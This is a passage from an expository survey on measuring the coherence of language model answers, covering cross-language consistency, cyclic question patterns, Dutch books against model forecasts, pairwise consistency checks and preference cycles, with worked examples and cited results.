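Training a model to be consistent across languages has been harder. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training data, but not the highest consistency. The method with the largest gains in consistency lost them when the models had to answer in their own words. A third method, which rewards the model for its answers across languages, carried over best to these free-form answers. On a model already trained in many languages,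 it also carried over best to languages left out of the PolyFact training.

A model can also write several paraphrases of a question before answering, without further training. Faghih and colleagues found that six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right this way, but some did so largely by attempting more questions. GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its share of wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1 benefited more clearly, with right answers up 2.4 points and wrong ones up only 0.2.

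## Coherence across many linked questions

A model can give the same answer to every wording of a question and still contradict itself across different questions. Some of these contradictions appear only when we put three or more answers together.

Suppose we ask a model which of three colleagues, Ann, Ben and Cem, will come to a meeting, and we ask about each pair separately. For every pair, its answer is that exactly one of the two will come, and that either is equally likely to be the one.

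Each answer makes sense alone, and the answers agree that Ann, Ben and Cem each come with probability 1/2. But no joint distribution fits all three answers. If exactly one of Ann and Ben comes, and exactly one of Ben and Cem comes, then Ann and Cem either both come or both stay away, which the third answer rules out.

Any two of the answers are consistent with each other. For example, the first two are both right if Ann and Cem come without Ben half the time and Ben comes alone the other half. A tester who compared the answers two at a time would find nothing wrong. If we treat each pair of people as a region, the regions form a cover, and the three answers are a splice of coherent models that agree wherever the regions overlap. The splice is not coherent, so checking each pair separately cannot establish coherence, even if the tester also compares the overlaps.

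Checking answers three at a time can also miss an inconsistency. Suppose 101 guests are assigned seats in a circle, and for every two neighbours the model predicts that exactly one will come, with probability 1/2 for each. These answers are inconsistent, because guests who come would have to alternate with guests who stay away, which is impossible in a circle with an odd number of seats. But leaving out any one answer makes the other 100 consistent.

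### When agreement on overlaps is enough

If we ask only about Ann and Ben and about Ben and Cem, the problem disappears. Any two answers that give Ben the same probability then fit at least one joint distribution, which we can write down:

P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) × P(b, c) / P(b),

where a, b and c stand for what Ann, Ben and Cem do. (If P(b) is 0, the result is 0.) In other words, we draw Ann's and Ben's behaviour from the first answer, then draw Cem's from the second, given what Ben does. Adding up over c gives back the first answer, and adding up over a gives back the second.

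We can extend this chain to a fourth person, Dia, if we ask about her only together with Cem. But if we also ask about Dia and Ann together, the chain becomes a ring, and the new answer may conflict with what the other answers imply about those two.

Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, trace the general rule to two sources. Vorob'ev proved it for probability distributions in 1962, and Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved the counterpart for database tables in 1983, apparently without knowing of the earlier work. Suppose each answer gives the joint probabilities for one group of statements. Agreement on the overlaps guarantees a joint distribution for all the statements exactly when the pattern of groups is *acyclic*. To find out whether it is, we repeat two steps for as long as either applies:

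1. If a statement belongs to only one group, delete it from that group.
2. If one group lies entirely inside another, delete the smaller group.

The pattern is acyclic if nothing is left at the end. Take the groups AB, BC and CD. Only the first contains A, so we delete A. That leaves B, which lies inside BC, so we delete the rest of the group. We delete CD in the same way, and then BC. With AB, BC and AC, every statement belongs to two groups and no group lies inside another, so we cannot delete anything.

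If we add the group ABC to these three, the pattern becomes acyclic, because ABC contains all the others. A tester can therefore ask for one forecast about all three people and compare each pair's answer with it. But with four people, forecasts for every group of three are not enough. The groups ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD again form a cyclic pattern, so the forecasts can agree on every overlap and still fit no joint distribution.

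A cyclic pattern makes a contradiction possible but not inevitable. If the model had described three independent coin tosses, its answers about the pairs would have fit a single joint distribution. Abramsky (2013) points out in *Relational Databases and Bell's Theorem* that the same mathematics describes a result in physics. Quantum mechanics predicts measurement statistics that agree on their overlaps but fit no joint distribution, and experiments confirm this.

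### The cost of checking a cyclic pattern

When the pattern is cyclic, we have to search for a joint distribution directly. With n statements there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, each with an unknown probability. The stated probabilities give linear equations for these unknowns, so we can use *linear programming*, a standard optimisation method, to check whether a solution exists. Three statements give eight unknowns, but 20 give about a million and 60 give about 10¹⁸.

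Some methods avoid listing every combination, but probably none is fast in every case. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, cites earlier proofs that deciding whether a set of stated probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. Checking all sets of at most k statements stays feasible if k is fixed. For instance, 60 statements have only 34,220 sets of three. But such checks can miss incoherence, as the circle of 101 people shows.

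Checking whether tables are consistent with each other is harder for whole-number counts than for probabilities. Suppose three offices publish the number of patients by age and region, by region and diagnosis, and by age and diagnosis, and we want to know whether any list of patients matches all three tables. In *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020), Atserias and Kolaitis prove that this problem is NP-complete for every fixed cyclic pattern of tables, including this one. If the tables contain probabilities, a linear program can solve the problem efficiently for a fixed pattern, because the solution may contain fractions.

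### Dutch books

We can also test coherence with hypothetical bets. Anyone may buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to the model's stated probability of that event. If the model gives rain a probability of 40%, a ticket on rain costs 40 cents. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.

In the meeting example, the model assigns probability 1 to exactly one of Ann and Ben coming, so we can sell it a $1 ticket that pays $1 if that happens. We do the same for the other two pairs and collect $3. At most two of the three events can happen together, so we pay out at most $2 and keep at least $1.

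The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. Coherence rules out a Dutch book because, if some joint distribution fits the probabilities, each ticket costs its average payout under that distribution. Every combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so none can make a profit in every outcome.

For the other direction, we treat the n stated probabilities as a point in n-dimensional space. The coherent points form a convex set, because any mixture of two joint distributions is another joint distribution. If the model's point lies outside this set, we can place a flat surface between the point and the set. The coordinates of a vector perpendicular to this surface give the number of tickets to buy or sell on each event to guarantee a profit.

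Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a linear program to find the best Dutch book. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Let bᵢ be the number of tickets bought on event i, with a negative number for tickets sold. The program chooses the bets to maximise the profit in the worst outcome,

min over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

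The limit on the total number of tickets keeps the profit finite. The maximum guaranteed profit is also the smallest number d for which we could make the probabilities coherent by changing each of them by at most d. A guaranteed profit of 0.01 therefore means that at least one answer has to change by one percentage point or more to make the probabilities coherent.

In their worked example, a model forecasts a stock's next-day return, measured in multiples of its recent standard deviation. It gives a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. No two of these probabilities conflict, but all three together do, because the first two ranges make up the third and their probabilities add up to 0.7833 instead of 0.8167.

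A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges, for about 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for about 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, it also falls in exactly one narrow range, so the bettor receives a third and pays out a third. Otherwise nobody pays anything. The bettor keeps about 0.0111 either way. We could remove the contradiction by raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide range by the same amount.

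This measure does not use outcomes, so it works for events that are still years away. But it does not measure accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### Results for fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which give 14 events, and asked each question in a separate session so that the model could not see its other answers. The average guaranteed profit varied almost 100-fold, from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

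The other experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Chance explains little of its incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking about all 14 events in a single query almost eliminated the incoherence. Irrelevant remarks increased it, by about tenfold in the worst case. One of the most harmful remarks was a note in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

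Next, the researchers asked about two stocks. As long as each question concerned only one stock, the two sets of answers together were exactly as incoherent as the worse set alone. This must be so because one stock's return doesn't logically restrict the other's. If one distribution fits the corrected answers for the first stock and another fits those for the second, their product is a joint distribution that fits both sets. Coherence is therefore local over a partition of the questions into sets with no logical links between them.

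The researchers then added 16 questions that linked the stocks, such as how likely it was that the first would fall in one range and the second in another. The guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024 on average, which is more than the model's average for a single stock in the first test. Some of the increase could reflect the larger number of questions, because a bettor can ignore extra questions, so adding them can never lower the guaranteed profit.

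To separate the two effects, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions, four about one stock and four about both. Half the sets were linked, meaning that the four joint questions covered every way one of the single-stock events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the other half, the joint questions were spread over different events, and their probabilities did not have to add up to any particular value. The profit was about 0.0010 higher in the linked sets. In a similar comparison using two days instead of two stocks, it was 0.0021 higher.

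Dragonevskiy suggests one reason a model's answers may conflict between sessions. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from an author who denies it. Each writes 80% of the time in their own style and 20% in the other's. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 80% when asked in the first style and 20% when asked in the second. Its answers within each style can be coherent, but a bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents in the second style and sell it back for 80 cents in the first. More text of the same kind would not remove the conflict, because the model already predicts that text as well as possible.

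### Checks on a few questions at a time

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took a more piecemeal approach in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, writing ten checks that each compare answers to between two and four questions. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and the probability that P and Q both happen must equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P.

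The tested models are from 2024. One of the best at the time, o1-mini, failed the check on opposites in more than half of cases. An answer failed only if its error was larger than about that of giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

Models that did better on the checks were usually more accurate too, but the link depended on the check. For the check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For opposites, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. A model can also pass several checks without any information about the questions by answering 50% to all of them, because its answers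 to opposites then add up to 1 and its answers to paraphrases agree.

Nine of the ten checks involve at most two basic statements, and the model's answers about Ann, Ben and Cem would pass all nine for every pair. The linear program would find the contradiction, because it uses everything that follows from the whole set of answers.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair inconsistent answers. Their program asks GPT-4o-mini a question along with some logically related ones, then adjusts the answers until they pass a given check. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but did not reliably help on other checks or make its forecasts more accurate.

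Repaired answers can fail even the check used to repair them. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program repairs each answer by comparing it with the next, so the first becomes about 55% and the second about 65%, and the two still disagree.

Accuracy did not improve, even though a known theorem, which Dragonevskiy restates, guarantees that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones lowers the total squared error whatever happens. Suppose a model gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain. The nearest coherent answers are 50% and 50%, which lower the total squared error from 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 to 0.50, whether or not it rains. But the guarantee applies only to the total. If it does rain, the answer to "Will it rain?" has become worse. The program from Paleka and colleagues keeps only the repaired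 answer to the original question, and the theorem does not guarantee that this answer will improve.

Training on some checks can carry over to others, at least in small models. Dragonevskiy trained models against a program that looks for Dutch books. The training cut the guaranteed profit from contradictions between opposites about 100-fold, and in every run the improvement extended to a more complex pattern that the training had not included. But half the runs produced a model that gave uninformative answers, until Dragonevskiy added a training term that rewards calibration. In a larger model, much of the apparent coherence came with near-certainty in most answers.

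Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, estimated probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models instead of asking the models for them. For each pair of statements, they tested whether the two probabilities were consistent with the probability of one statement given the other. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs were exactly consistent. The corrections needed were usually modest, typically 1.5 percentage points for city locations and 6.2 for word definitions. However, they tested each pair separately, so these figures do not limit how incoherent a model's beliefs could be as a whole. The answers about the meeting, for example, would need no correction in any pair.

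### Cycles of preferences

Preferences can also be consistent in pairs but not as a whole. Suppose a model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. No ranking fits all three preferences, although any two of them fit some ranking. Someone could exploit this with a *money pump*, the counterpart of a Dutch book. If the model has juice, it will pay a small fee to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice. It then has juice again and has paid three fees.

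If the model makes a strict choice between every two options, we only need to look for cycles of three. To see why, take a longer cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and the chain continues through other options until the last one beats A. The model must also have chosen between A and C.

- If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three.
- If it prefers A to C, we can leave out B, which gives a cycle with one option fewer.

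If we repeat this step, we eventually reach a cycle of three. With 20 options there are 1,140 groups of three to check.

We can even count the cycles of three without looking at the groups. Let wᵢ be the number of options that option i beats. A group of three without a cycle contains exactly one option that beats the other two, and a group with a cycle contains none. Option i beats both of the others in wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2 groups, so the number of cycles of three among n options is

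n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σwᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

For tea, coffee and juice, every wᵢ is 1, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 cycle. As with demographic parity, a few counts can be enough where verdicts would not be, but a tester still has to compare every pair of options to get them.

Checking groups of three is no longer enough if some comparisons are missing. Suppose a model chooses only between A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, and prefers the first option each time. Its choices form a cycle of four but no cycle of three, because we never compared all three pairs in any group of three. In the same way, a cycle of any length can occur without a shorter one. Such cycles are much easier to find than incoherent probabilities. A program can find them by following the choices from one option to the next, in time proportional to the number of options and comparisons. If the compared pairs don't form a loop, some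 ranking fits the answers whatever the model chooses.

Data on what people buy on a budget normally lack some comparisons. A shopper who buys one basket when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first, but many pairs of baskets are never compared this way. The standard test, described in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), therefore follows chains of revealed preferences of any length. Choices fail the test if a chain leads from basket x to basket y, but the shopper once bought y when x would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices pass exactly when they could come from someone who always picks the affordable basket that scores highest on some fixed scale.

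Andrews also summarises several measurements on language models. In one, from 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems and found average consistency scores above 0.997 out of 1, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Each problem involved only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets, so tests with more goods and budgets might find more inconsistencies.

More recent results are mixed. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models on the standard axioms for choices under risk, one of which rules out preference cycles. They found widespread violations, but considerably fewer when the models reasoned longer. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfied such axioms, though some of the goals their choices implied were unappealing.

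Wen (2025) found that budget choices became substantially less consistent when the prompt assigned the model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions, because there is no clear reason for an economist and a biotechnology expert to have the same preferences.
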